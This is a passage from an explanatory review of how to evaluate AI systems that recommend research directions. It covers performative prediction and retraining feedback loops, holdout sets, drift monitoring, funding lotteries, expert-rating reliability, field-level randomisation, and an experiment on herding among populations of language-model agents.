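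Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested their methods on American census data about income, to which they added simulated effects of prediction. A model that took past forecasts as an input predicted outcomes under a new system about as well as a model trained on those outcomes, provided the past forecasts contained random noise, came from a more complicated model or were rounded. When the forecasts were an exact linear function of the other features, the model attributed the entire outcome to the forecast and made larger errors under the new system than a model that ignored forecasts. So a developer shouldn't assume that adding past forecasts as an input will help. The simulated effects were also designed to fit the methods' assumptions, so the tests don't show how often real responses fit them.

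All of these methods require a record of what the system forecast, which public datasets seldom include. Developers of research recommenders can at least save every forecast, its date and who saw it, even before anyone has decided how to analyse the data.

### How retraining can make a system look better

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining their models. For System A, retraining moves the forecast from 40% towards 70%. The developer trains the first version on data from years when nobody had seen the forecasts, and each later version on outcomes observed while the previous version was in use. The table also shows each version's score.

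| Version | Published forecast | Pursued after publication | Deployed Brier score | Unexposed Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 55% | 0.270 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 55% | 62.5% | 0.240 | 0.263 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 66.25% | 0.225 | 0.291 |
| 4 | 66.25% | 68.125% | 0.218 | 0.309 |
| Limit | 70% | 70% | 0.210 | 0.330 |

Each version has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score than the last because retraining has taught the system how researchers respond to its own forecasts. The first version was exactly right about what researchers would have done without it, and every later version is further from that figure. A developer who looked only at deployed accuracy could easily conclude that the system was learning more about science.

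Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, together with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, worked out in 2020 when this process settles down. They call a model performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that its own release produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(\theta; z)$$

As before, $\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})$ is the distribution of cases after the release of model $\theta_{PS}$, and $\ell$ is the loss. Retraining a stable model on these cases returns the same model. For System A, the stable forecast is the self-consistent one, 70%, even though publishing 100% would score better after deployment.

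Retraining is guaranteed to converge to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The symbol $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The minimum curvature of the loss is $\gamma$, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. For System A, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, and both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are 2 for squared error, so the condition holds. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable forecast by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is 0.5 here, so the distance falls from 30 points to 15, then 7.5, then 3.75. If researchers take three years to respond to each version, the fourth version appears nine years after the first.

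When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. The earlier funding panel supported only directions with forecasts below 50%, so a developer who starts at 40% will next publish 80%, then 20%, then 80% again, and will be badly wrong every time. Perdomo, Zrnic and their co-workers also show that a loss without enough curvature can make retraining alternate between two extremes, even if the model has only a tiny influence on the data.

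Retraining can also settle on different forecasts depending on the first one. In the earlier example with self-consistent forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90%, a first forecast of 45% leads to 30% and then 10%, while a first forecast of 55% leads to 70% and then 90%. A small error in the first version could therefore determine whether researchers take up the direction, and every later version would seem to confirm the mistaken forecast.

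### Learning less by changing more

*Performative Learning Theory*, by Rodemann and colleagues, gives upper limits on how wrong a retrained model can be. These limits rise as a larger share of the sample responds to the model's forecasts. If the responses are strong enough, the limits also rise exponentially with the number of rounds of retraining.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with German employment records. A job centre might use forecasts of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and the training then changes the outcomes. Among 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 had at least one recorded feature change within 14 days. They calculate with 95% confidence that the retrained model's average loss on the original population exceeds its loss on the changed sample by no more than 0.3. The 3% of people whose records changed account for 0.29 of this bound, and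 sampling uncertainty accounts for the other 0.01.

An allowance of 0.3 is generous, because a forecaster who always said 50% would have a loss of only 0.69 on the same scale. The true gap may be much smaller. The records also contained no forecasts, so Rodemann and colleagues had to treat the observed changes as if forecasts had caused them.

They advise relying on the model trained before any forecasts had influenced the data, and using later data to estimate how many people respond to forecasts. A recommender's developer could follow this advice by keeping the last version trained on literature from before the release. But the theory behind the advice assumes that the data change only in response to forecasts. Science also changes for other reasons, and after a few years the old model will lack information about new instruments, methods and concepts.

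### When a successful response misleads the next version

Retraining can also make a system underestimate a problem that people solved because of its warnings. Fybish and Susnjak describe this danger for hospital readmission models. If follow-up care prevents high-risk patients from being readmitted, a model retrained on the results will learn to rate such patients as low-risk, and it may then underestimate the risk for similar patients who don't get the care.

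A recommender that looks for neglected directions could make the same mistake. Suppose it identifies 100 valuable directions, each with a 10% chance of being pursued without support, and a funder supports 80 of them. Researchers pursue 60% of the supported directions and 10% of the others, or 50 in total. After retraining on these results, the system forecasts a 50% chance that similar directions will be pursued, so they no longer look neglected. If the funder withdraws its support, the rate falls back to 10%.

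The remedy is to make separate forecasts for directions with and without support. The forecasts would then be 60% with support and 10% without, and the funder could see that its grants were making a difference, but only if the 20 unsupported directions resemble the 80 supported ones. Funding panels usually choose the proposals they think are strongest, so part of the gap may reflect the panel's judgement rather than the effect of the money.

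### Choosing what to monitor

Developers who want to know when a released system has gone wrong face a similar problem. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways to detect this, again using hospital readmission as the example. The hypothetical system makes two forecasts for each patient, one with a follow-up appointment and one without. The doctor decides whether to schedule the appointment, and the hospital later sees whether the patient returns within 30 days.

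The hospital could monitor any of three things:

- whether "readmitted" and "not readmitted" forecasts are right often enough on average;
- whether they are right often enough within each of several chosen groups of patients;
- whether the predicted probabilities are too extreme for any group.

Doctors' choices can distort the first two. If doctors mainly treat patients the system rates as high-risk, the untreated patients are mostly low-risk, and forecasts that an untreated patient will stay at home look better than they are. Feng and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely for someone like them. In the funding example, each of the 20 unsupported directions would count five times, so together they would represent all 100.

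The correction fails when nobody like a given patient ever receives the other treatment, because there is no outcome to weight. Feng and colleagues point out that this becomes more likely as the system gets more accurate. Similarly, a panel that completely trusts a good recommender may never fund a low-scored direction, so evaluators can't check how such directions would have turned out with funding.

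In simulations, Feng and colleagues tested each approach both with doctors choosing the treatment and with treatment assigned at random. They made patients' risks rise abruptly after the 500th patient and set each method to have a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. A method that ignored the doctors' response was the fastest to detect the change when it affected all patients, partly because the system's release had already lowered the method's measure of accuracy, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Of the methods that accounted for the response, checking for extreme probabilities was consistently the best at detecting the change.

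Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients who had follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected patients without follow-up, because doctors who chose freely already left many patients without it. Checking for extreme probabilities worked about equally well either way.

A research recommender could use that check by comparing its forecasts for funded and unfunded directions with what happened to each. Without random assignment, the check is valid only if the system's features capture everything that affects both the funder's choice and the outcome. That is unlikely, because the panel knows things about applicants that the features leave out. A funder that awarded some grants by lottery would avoid this problem. Alarms would also come slowly, because a research direction may take years to produce an outcome, whereas each patient's outcome in the simulated hospital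 is known within a month.

### Holdout sets

The most direct remedy for all these problems is a holdout set, a random selection of directions that the developer keeps free of the system's influence. This is a small experiment, but it can run continuously alongside an ordinary release. Like the hidden directions in a trial, it lets the developer test and retrain the system on outcomes that the previous version didn't cause.

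The developer has to analyse the holdout separately. If System A withheld 10% of its directions but trained on all outcomes mixed together, its forecasts would still drift upwards until they satisfied

$$p = 0.9\,(0.35 + 0.5p) + 0.1 \times 0.40$$

which gives about 65%, hardly better than the 70% it would reach with no holdout. Training only on the holdout would keep the forecast at 40%. The system could then report that figure as what would happen without its influence, and use the other directions to estimate what happens with it.

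A larger holdout gives better estimates but withholds more advice. For an outcome with a 40% chance, 100 withheld directions give a 95% margin of error of about ±10 points, and 1,000 give about ±3. To balance accuracy against cost, let $N$ be the number of directions that the system could show, $n$ the number it withholds, and $k$ the cost of withholding one. The squared error of an estimated rate shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so suppose that errors in the forecasts cost $c/n$ for each direction shown. The total cost is

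$$kn + (N - n)\frac{c}{n}$$

and it is lowest when $n = \sqrt{Nc/k}$. If $N$ is 10,000 and $c$ is four times $k$, the best holdout has 200 directions, or 2% of the total. With 40,000 directions it has 400, or 1%. Larger systems can therefore withhold a smaller share, although a developer who wanted accurate estimates for each field would need a holdout in every one of them.

These values of $c$ and $k$ are invented. In medicine a holdout can do grave harm, because patients may go without a treatment that the model recommends, and Fybish and Susnjak warn that this raises ethical problems. Withholding a research direction seems less serious in most cases, because researchers can still think of the idea themselves. The developer can also limit the harm by releasing each direction after a fixed period and withholding a new one in its place.

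A developer could withhold the system from some people rather than withhold some directions from everyone. For example, a random selection of universities might go without recommendations for two years. Their researchers would still read papers and hear conference talks by people who had used the system, so it would gradually influence their choices too. Temporarily switching the system off for everyone would have a similar problem, because projects that began on its advice would continue long after it stopped.

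The system still has some influence on withheld directions. If it has drawn hundreds of researchers into a neighbouring topic, a withheld direction has more related papers and more people able to work on it. The holdout then shows what happens to a direction without its own recommendation, in a field that the system's other recommendations have already changed.

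## Were the recommended directions worth pursuing?

A forecast that researchers will pursue a direction is no reason to think they should. Khosrowi imagines two well-connected institutions whose researchers often look for links between their specialities. A system could correctly predict that they will combine two ideas, even if other combinations would be more worthwhile. Hype, funding bias and the power of established groups also affect which research gets done, and a system trained on published papers learns to predict their effects. Khosrowi calls the step from "likely" to "worthwhile" a naturalistic fallacy, which means inferring how things ought to be from how they are.

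Neglect doesn't show that a direction is worth pursuing either, since researchers may be neglecting it because it is a bad idea. This is a problem for developers who look for directions that nobody would find without help. Khosrowi concludes that recommendations need an independent standard for what is worth pursuing. He wants developers to state which values their systems promote, get the research community to agree to those values, and show that the recommendations serve them. He thinks current systems fail at the first step.

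People could perhaps set the goals and let the system find directions that serve them, but Khosrowi objects that goals often change as research proceeds. Machine learning researchers, for example, discovered many bias and fairness problems only as the field advanced, and those problems then changed what they worked on. Evaluators still need to choose a standard before they see the results, since otherwise a developer could pick whichever one makes the system look best. If people disagree about what matters, evaluators can report the results under several standards.

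### Accuracy, steering and value

System A, the invented recommender, had a deployed Brier score of 0.21 and a steering effect of 30 extra directions. Its value is a separate quantity, the worth of the research people did minus the worth of what they would have done without the system.

Suppose 30 laboratories each gave up another project to take on the extra directions. Twelve of the new directions produce something useful, but 15 of the abandoned projects would have. Science ends up with three fewer useful results, even though System A is accurate and influential. If only five of the abandoned projects would have succeeded, science ends up with seven more. System A's accuracy and steering effect are the same in both cases, so neither measure shows whether it expanded useful research or misdirected it.

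To judge whether a recommended direction was worth pursuing, evaluators need an outcome that people want for its own sake, such as a treatment that works. Citation and paper counts are poor substitutes because a recommendation can raise them just by drawing researchers to a direction.

Even in a randomised trial with a good outcome measure, comparing success rates among only the directions researchers pursued can mislead evaluators. Suppose that researchers pursue 40 of 100 hidden directions and get 20 useful results, while they pursue 70 of 100 shown directions and get 32. The system has led to 12 more useful results, although the success rate among pursued directions has fallen from 50% to 46%. Evaluators should count useful results among all the directions in each group, whether or not anyone pursued them, and then subtract what researchers gave up elsewhere.

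### The results of research that nobody did

If a funder supports only the directions that a recommender ranks highest, the other directions have no results, so evaluators can judge the recommender only on the directions it selected.

Grant review has the same problem. Suppose a panel's scores correlate at 0.5 with the eventual worth of the proposals, and the panel funds the top fifth. If scores and worth both follow a bell curve, the correlation among the funded proposals is only about 0.26, because their scores are fairly similar. An evaluator who studied only funded projects would underestimate the panel's judgement.

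Following up the rejected proposals can cause the opposite mistake of overrating the panel, because the grant itself helps the funded projects succeed. If 60% of funded projects and 30% of rejected ones succeed, but a grant adds 30 percentage points to any project's chance of success, the panel did no better than choosing at random.

In computing, evaluators can sometimes obtain the missing results. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) studied an AI agent that does machine learning research by writing programs, running them and trying to improve the best one. The agent can write programs much faster than it can run them, so it wrote 15 candidates at a time, a language model compared them in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. In one version, the model read the candidates' code and the results of earlier programs. In another, it could also run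 small pilot experiments for five minutes.

They ran the agent ten times on each of 20 tasks, giving each run 24 hours on one graphics processor. A score of 0 is the worst result by any agent, and 1 is the best published result when the benchmark came out.

| How the agent chose a candidate | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reading code and earlier results | 0.711 |
| By also running pilot experiments | 0.729 |
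| By running every candidate in full | 0.748 |

The last row supplies the missing outcomes, because Foster and colleagues ran all the candidates. They then picked the one with the best validation score and counted only its running time toward the agent's total. Choosing by reading achieved 42% of the improvement over random choice that running everything did, and choosing by pilot experiments achieved 70%. But the evidence that the models helped at all is modest. A run with either model had about a 59% chance of beating a run without one on a randomly chosen task, and both 95% confidence intervals only just excluded 50%.

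Steering can't explain these scores, because a program's performance on the hidden test data doesn't depend on what the model predicted. But running every candidate shows only which one scores best now, and a candidate with a mediocre score might lead to better programs later.

Foster and colleagues ran into this difficulty with the 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs that they used to develop their models. They counted a program as the better of its pair if it or one of its descendants reached the higher score. The earlier agent had built mostly on programs that scored well immediately, so those programs had more chances to produce a successful descendant. A program that scored poorly at first but had great potential might have had no such chance. Foster and colleagues acknowledge this bias and base their main claims on the new runs.

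### Funding lotteries

Few funders could pay for every proposal to find out which ones they should have chosen, but some already choose partly at random. The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has assessors decide which applications meet a quality threshold, then selects among those by lottery. Comparing the funded and unfunded applications in the lottery then shows what the funding achieved.

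A lottery like this could also test a recommender. The developer would seal its scores for all the shortlisted proposals before the draw, and evaluators would later compare four groups. Suppose there are 100 proposals in each group, and these percentages lead to useful results:

| | Not funded | Funded | Effect of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scored proposals | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Low-scored proposals | 10% | 35% | 25 points |

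The high-scored proposals do better both with and without money, so the recommender predicts success well, but it would be a bad guide to funding. Given 100 proposals of each kind and 100 grants, a funder who followed the scores would get 50 useful results, 40 from the funded proposals and 10 from the others. Funding the low-scored proposals instead would produce 65. This might be because the high-scored proposals come from established laboratories that can find money elsewhere.

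The Health Research Council of New Zealand began funding shortlisted applicants at random in 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, followed 88 researchers who had won or lost in this lottery for an average of 3.8 years. Philip Clarke, who worked on the study, told the Health Economics Research Centre that the results were inconclusive on whether funding affected later output, but that the study was an important proof of concept. The study was small for detecting such effects. Evaluators would need about 350 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 30% to 40% in the share of useful projects. The study's outcomes included publications, citations and media impact, which do not measure value directly.

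Lotteries since then have produced more evidence about applicants than about research. The British Academy introduced its draw in 2022 and extended it to another grant scheme in autumn 2024, and Clarke and Adrian Barnett are helping to analyse the results. According to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, non-white scholars' share of applications rose from 25% to 35% over the first four rounds, and their share of awards from 19% to 34%. These figures matter for fairness, but they don't show whether the funded projects were worth more than the others.

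The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation of an Austrian programme that has run since 2019. Scientists first screen anonymous applications for plausibility, then a jury selects a fundable pool, and winners are chosen partly at random. The funder tells applicants in advance that it accepts failure. The same assurance could help in evaluating recommenders, since researchers who don't fear the consequences may be more willing to report projects that failed.

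Nobody seems to have sealed a recommender's scores before any of these draws. Even if someone did, the results would cover only shortlisted proposals, not those the assessors rejected, which might include some of the most original.

### Carrying out ideas chosen at random

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) dealt with missing outcomes by paying researchers to carry out ideas they had not chosen. The ideas came from an earlier study in which human experts and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed new ways of prompting language models. Reviewers in that study judged the AI ideas significantly more novel than the human ones.

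For the new study, each participant named the topics they wanted to work on, such as coding or safety, and received a random idea from one of them without knowing whether a person or the AI agent had written it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Forty-three researchers finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. Another 58 experts, who also did not know where the ideas came from, then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code, four or five for each project. Wen and colleagues later used these projects to test their own forecasting system.

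The table gives the average scores out of 10 before and after researchers carried out the ideas.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 1.3 |

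The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas at first but lower at the end on every measure. Their scores fell significantly more, but the final gap could be due to chance. Reviews of the same project aren't independent, so counting all 181 reviews separately overstates the evidence. Under that analysis, the human ideas do significantly better on everything except novelty.

Reviewers' scores for the proposals mostly correlated only weakly with their scores for the resulting projects. Rating proposals may therefore be a poor way to choose directions. Among the AI ideas, the proposals that reviewers found more exciting even tended to become less exciting projects.

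Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they could see when a method barely improved on a simple alternative or when the experiments left out an obvious comparison. The participants also couldn't carry out some of the AI ideas as proposed. Six called for evaluation by people, such as native speakers of several languages, and the participants used cheaper automatic evaluation instead. But when Si and colleagues left those six projects out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

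Random assignment prevented researchers from trying only the ideas that looked best, and blinding guarded against prejudice for or against AI. Reviewers thought researchers had followed both kinds of idea about equally faithfully (6.5 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.4 for AI ideas), and gave the code for both kinds the same average rating.

Sixty-six people signed up and 23 did not finish. One stopped because the idea was too vague, and the rest gave personal reasons, but people with dull ideas might have been more willing to stop for such reasons. Those who carried out human ideas spent longer on them (113 hours on average, compared with 94), while those with AI ideas knew their topics better (3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.9). In such a small study, these remaining differences could have affected the scores.

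The study was also designed to answer a narrower question than whether a recommender benefits science. Researchers carried out the ideas they were given, so the results don't show which ideas they would have chosen or what they would have done instead. Hundred-hour projects on prompting may be a poor guide to research that takes years. The final scores are also opinions, though about results rather than proposed ideas.

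### Hypotheses that people would miss

In some fields, calculations can measure a hypothesis's promise without relying on opinion. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) used such calculations to assess hypotheses that nobody had yet investigated.

They started with a network that links each paper to its authors and to the materials and properties it mentions. A program takes random walks through the network. A walk might go from a property to a paper that mentions it, then to one of that paper's authors, then to another paper by the same author, and then to a material in that second paper. If walks from a property often lead to a certain material, researchers who study the property are likely to think of that material.

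The method predicted well what researchers would do next. Using literature from before 2001, it selected 50 materials for each of three electrical properties. On average, its precision (the share of its predictions that researchers later published as discoveries) was about twice that of a model trained only on the text of the papers. For COVID-19, 36–38% of the treatments and vaccines it selected entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the text-only model. But a treatment enters a trial because researchers think it is worth testing, so this result shows that researchers pursued the treatments and doesn't show that the treatments worked.

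Sourati and Evans then reversed the method to find plausible hypotheses that people would probably miss. They combined two measures for each material: how plausible the existing literature made it, and how far it lay from the researchers who studied the property. A setting between −1 and 1 controlled the balance. At 0, only plausibility counted. Positive settings favoured hypotheses further from the experts, and at 1 only distance counted.

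To find out whether the neglected hypotheses were any good, they calculated a separate score for about 45% of the properties:

- for materials that turn heat into electricity, a measure of electrical performance from quantum-mechanical calculations;
- for ferroelectric materials, the estimated strength of their electric polarisation;
- for diseases, how close a drug lies to the disease in a network of interacting proteins.

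As the setting rose past zero, scientists became much less likely to publish the hypotheses, but the calculated scores generally didn't fall until about 0.4. Before that, they were even higher on average than the scores of published discoveries. The most promising range was 0.2 to 0.3. In the University of Chicago's *Human-aware A.I. helps accelerate scientific discoveries, new research shows*, Evans explains that scientists gain influence when others use their work, which encourages them to stay close to what their peers are studying. They may therefore keep searching a field after its best discoveries have been made.

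This is a better test of value than most because evaluators can calculate a score for every candidate, including those nobody pursues, and no recommendation can change the score. Sourati and Evans also avoided assuming that hypotheses are good because they are neglected, an inference Khosrowi warns against.

But they did not test the neglected hypotheses in a laboratory. A drug that lies close to a disease in a protein network may interact with it without helping the patient. A material with excellent electrical properties may be too expensive or toxic to use. The calculations also rely on accepted theory, so they might give a low score to a hypothesis that would overturn it. Many research questions, especially outside the natural sciences, have no comparable calculation.

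### Can expert ratings take the place of results?

Evaluators often ask experts to rate ideas because it is much quicker than waiting for results. SciMuse shows that the ratings depend heavily on the question asked. Gu and Krenn (2024) report in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* that research group leaders rated its suggestions 2.40 out of 5 for interest on average, and that the most common score was 1.

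Some of the suggestions combined concepts that Gu and Krenn's citation model predicted would be highly cited together. Experts found these slightly less interesting than suggestions based on random pairs of concepts, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A developer who judged the suggestions by predicted citations would therefore have reached a different conclusion from one who asked experts what interested them.

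Gu and Krenn define interest as enough curiosity to justify further thought or discussion, which is not quite the same as an idea being worth pursuing. An expert can find an idea interesting but impractical, or important but too obvious to be interesting.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists a wider range of questions. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers. The 6,749 scientists who responded gave 25,139 sets of ratings, each covering a hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and the scientist's willingness to adopt it.

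An extra point for probability went with 0.31 points more willingness to adopt a hypothesis, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. Senior scientists were less willing to adopt AI ideas, even though they did not rate the quality of those ideas any lower. A system that learned to get high ratings from these scientists might recommend safe, familiar work, and its score would depend partly on who the raters were.

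Replacing the experts with language models doesn't solve the problem. Bao and colleagues asked general-purpose models to rate the hypotheses, and no model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any question. A model they trained on the scientists' ratings did better. In biology, it agreed with the scientists 69% of the time about which of two hypotheses was more novel. But a model trained this way is likely to learn the scientists' biases too.

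Human reviewers also often disagree with one another. Bao and colleagues found that when one conference reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer agreed only 61% of the time. If one paper in each pair is better and the two reviewers are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, each is right about 73% of the time, because $0.73^2 + 0.27^2 \approx 0.61$. Shared biases would make the true figure lower.

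Experts can rate the same idea differently a few weeks later. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas came from an AI system. The seventh came from a human, and each researcher saw it both times without being warned that it would be repeated. Scores for this repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points out of 10, which could be due to chance. But individual scores varied so much that a researcher's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to show with confidence that their opinion had changed.

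Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the AI system to match the first set of ratings and used it to select ideas for the second. The new selection seemed better, but the gain disappeared once they allowed for the change in the repeated idea's scores. The adjustment may still have helped, because the correction has a margin of error of almost 0.6 points and the comparison could have missed a small improvement. On average, nearly half of the ideas in the second round had also been in the first, which left less room for improvement.

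The recommender can also change the ratings it receives. Suppose it persuades many chemists to work on a certain kind of catalyst. Their research will then look more like the system's suggestions, and if they prefer ideas like their own, they will rate its next suggestions higher even if the system hasn't improved. People may also come to think a topic is important because so many of their colleagues now work on it.

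Evaluators can reduce this influence by collecting ratings before the release, hiding where each idea came from, and asking some experts who have never used the system. Repeating an old idea, as Zhang and colleagues did, helps detect whether raters have become more generous in general. Evaluators should also repeat some old ideas about catalysts that the system never recommended, because an old idea about an unrelated subject wouldn't reveal that chemists had become more generous only towards catalysts.

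## How can an effect on a whole field be measured?

A chemist who takes up a recommended catalyst has less time for other work. A trial that compares shown and hidden directions normally ignores this, because it assumes that showing one direction doesn't change the outcomes of the others. Statisticians call such effects interference, and they can make even a carefully run trial give a wrong estimate of the effect on a whole field.

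Suppose System A scores 200 directions highly, and researchers would pursue 40 in every 100 of them without the system. Evaluators show researchers a random 100 and hide the rest. Because the number of researchers is limited, some of those who take up a shown direction do so instead of working on a hidden one.

| | Without the system | During the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 100 shown directions | 40 pursued | 70 pursued |
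| 100 hidden directions | 40 pursued | 30 pursued |
| All 200 | 80 pursued | 100 pursued |

The evaluators see only the right-hand column, so they report a steering effect of $70 - 30 = 40$ points. The true effect on the shown directions is 30 points. The field gains only 20 projects, because researchers start 30 they otherwise wouldn't have and give up 10 they would have pursued. Losses in another field may offset even those 20, if the researchers came from somewhere the trial didn't cover.

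A trial can show a large gap between shown and hidden directions even when the field as a whole has gained nothing. If pursuit of the shown directions rises to 55 and pursuit of the hidden ones falls to 25, the total is still 80, but the gap is 30 points, the same as System A would produce without interference.

Interference also distorts measurements of forecasting skill. Suppose System A had privately forecast a 40% chance that researchers would pursue each direction. That would have been exactly right about what they would do without the system. But researchers pursued only 30 of the hidden directions, so the forecasts look too high, and a developer who retrained the system on the hidden group would wrongly lower them to 30%.

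### Randomising whole fields

The usual remedy is to randomise larger units, so that directions competing for the same people end up in the same group. Evaluators release the system in a random half of the fields and compare total pursuit between the two halves. Researchers who move from one direction to another within a field then don't change its total. If recommendations spread mainly by word of mouth, it makes more sense to randomise communities of researchers, such as the members of a specialist society.

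Showing everything in some fields and nothing in others doesn't reveal what happens to directions left off the list. That matters because most directions will always be left off. Evaluators can find out by also varying the share of directions that they show in each field. The results might look like this:

| Share of directions shown | Shown directions pursued | Hidden directions pursued | All directions pursued |
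|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% | 40% |
| A quarter | 76% | 36% | 46% |
| Half | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Three quarters | 62% | 22% | 52% |
| All | 52% | – | 52% |

In every field with both shown and hidden directions, the gap between them is 40 points. An ordinary trial in any of these fields would therefore produce the same result, even though the gain for the whole field ranges from 6 to 12 points. The gain stops growing once three quarters of the directions are shown, perhaps because the field has run out of people. The column for hidden directions shows how much the recommendations take away from directions that are not shown.

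Comparing fields with and without recommendations only works if researchers rarely move between them. If the system draws physicists from a field without recommendations into one that has them, the comparison exaggerates the gain, as before. Evaluators can merge fields that share many authors, but each merger leaves fewer fields to compare.

### Why a few fields are not enough

Directions in the same field tend to rise and fall together, since a new instrument or a funding cut affects many of them at once. So 4,000 directions in 20 fields provide much less information than 4,000 unrelated ones. The standard error of the difference between the two groups of fields is roughly

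$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{m}\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of fields in each group, $m$ is the number of directions in each field and $p$ is the typical rate of pursuit. The symbol $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the fields' underlying pursuit rates, which would differ between fields even if nobody had a recommender.

With 10 fields in each group, 200 directions per field and a $\tau$ of 10 percentage points, the 95% margin of error is about ±10 points, which is as large as the gain from showing half of the directions. If all 4,000 directions were independent, the margin would be about ±3 points. Adding directions shrinks only the second term in the bracket, so even with unlimited directions in each field, the margin would stay above ±9 points. Evaluators would need nearly 20 fields in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gain.

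Adjusting for how busy each field was before the trial can narrow the margin of error. If past rates predict later ones well enough to halve $\tau$, the margin with 10 fields in each group falls to about ±6 points.

### Releasing the system in stages

A funder may refuse to leave half the fields without a system it has paid for, but it might accept a staggered release, in which five randomly chosen fields receive the recommendations each year until all 20 have them. Evaluators can then compare each field with its own past and with the fields still waiting, which accounts for lasting differences between fields and for trends that affect all of them.

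The weakness of this design is that research responds slowly. If a list takes three years to change what people publish, the last five fields receive theirs just as the first five begin to respond, and no field is left for comparison. Longer gaps between stages would help, but the trial might then run longer than the recommender stays in use.

Evaluators can safely compare a field that has just received the system only with fields that have not yet received it. If the system is still raising pursuit by 5 points a year in a field that received it earlier, and pursuit also rises by 5 points in the field that has just received it, comparing the two suggests that the system does nothing.

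### AI agents choosing what to read

No published trial seems to have randomised a research recommender across whole fields. The community-level design is much easier to run with AI agents, because an experimenter can create as many separate communities as the budget allows. Chupilkin reported such an experiment in September 2026 in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*.

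The agents were 1,000 separate runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. Each received, in random order, the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and could choose any number to read in full. Chupilkin divided the agents into ten communities of 100, who chose one after another. In five communities, the agents chose independently. In the other five, each agent also saw how many earlier agents in its community had chosen each paper.

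Chupilkin measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper receives the same number of selections and approaches 1 if a few papers receive nearly all of them. To measure how far two communities diverged, he used the total variation between them:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|s_{iA} - s_{iB}\right|$$

where $s_{iA}$ is paper $i$'s share of all the selections in community A, and $s_{iB}$ is its share in community B. A value of 0.1 means that one community would have to move 10% of its selections to other papers to match the other.

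| | Independent communities | Communities that saw earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.29 | 14.32 |
| Papers chosen at least once, average community | 74.8 | 53.4 |
| Papers chosen at least once, all five communities | 90 | 73 |
| Average Gini coefficient | 0.753 | 0.844 |
| Average total variation | 0.073 | 0.106 |

Seeing earlier choices made the agents' reading narrower within each community and less alike between communities. Shorter lists don't explain this. When Chupilkin randomly discarded selections until every community had 1,404, the Gini coefficients hardly changed, although the gap in total variation between the two conditions narrowed (0.087 against 0.107). The ranking of papers was very similar in both conditions (a correlation of 0.953), so seeing earlier choices mostly strengthened preferences the agents already shared.

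Each condition had only five communities, but all five that saw earlier choices had higher Gini coefficients than all five that didn't. If seeing those choices made no difference, that would happen by chance once in 252 times. The result is so clear because communities built from copies of one model vary little. The independent ones had coefficients between 0.747 and 0.761. Real fields vary far more, so evaluators would learn much less from five of each.

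### A head start for some papers

Chupilkin then tested whether arbitrary popularity could redirect attention. He chose 20 papers of middling appeal and created ten pairs of new communities, with ten agents in each community. In one community of each pair, ten randomly chosen papers each started with five fictitious selections and the other ten started with none. He reversed the two sets in the other community. Agents chose a paper 60.00% of the time when it started with fictitious selections and 14.45% of the time when it didn't, a difference of 45.55 points (95% confidence interval 41.20 to 49.90).

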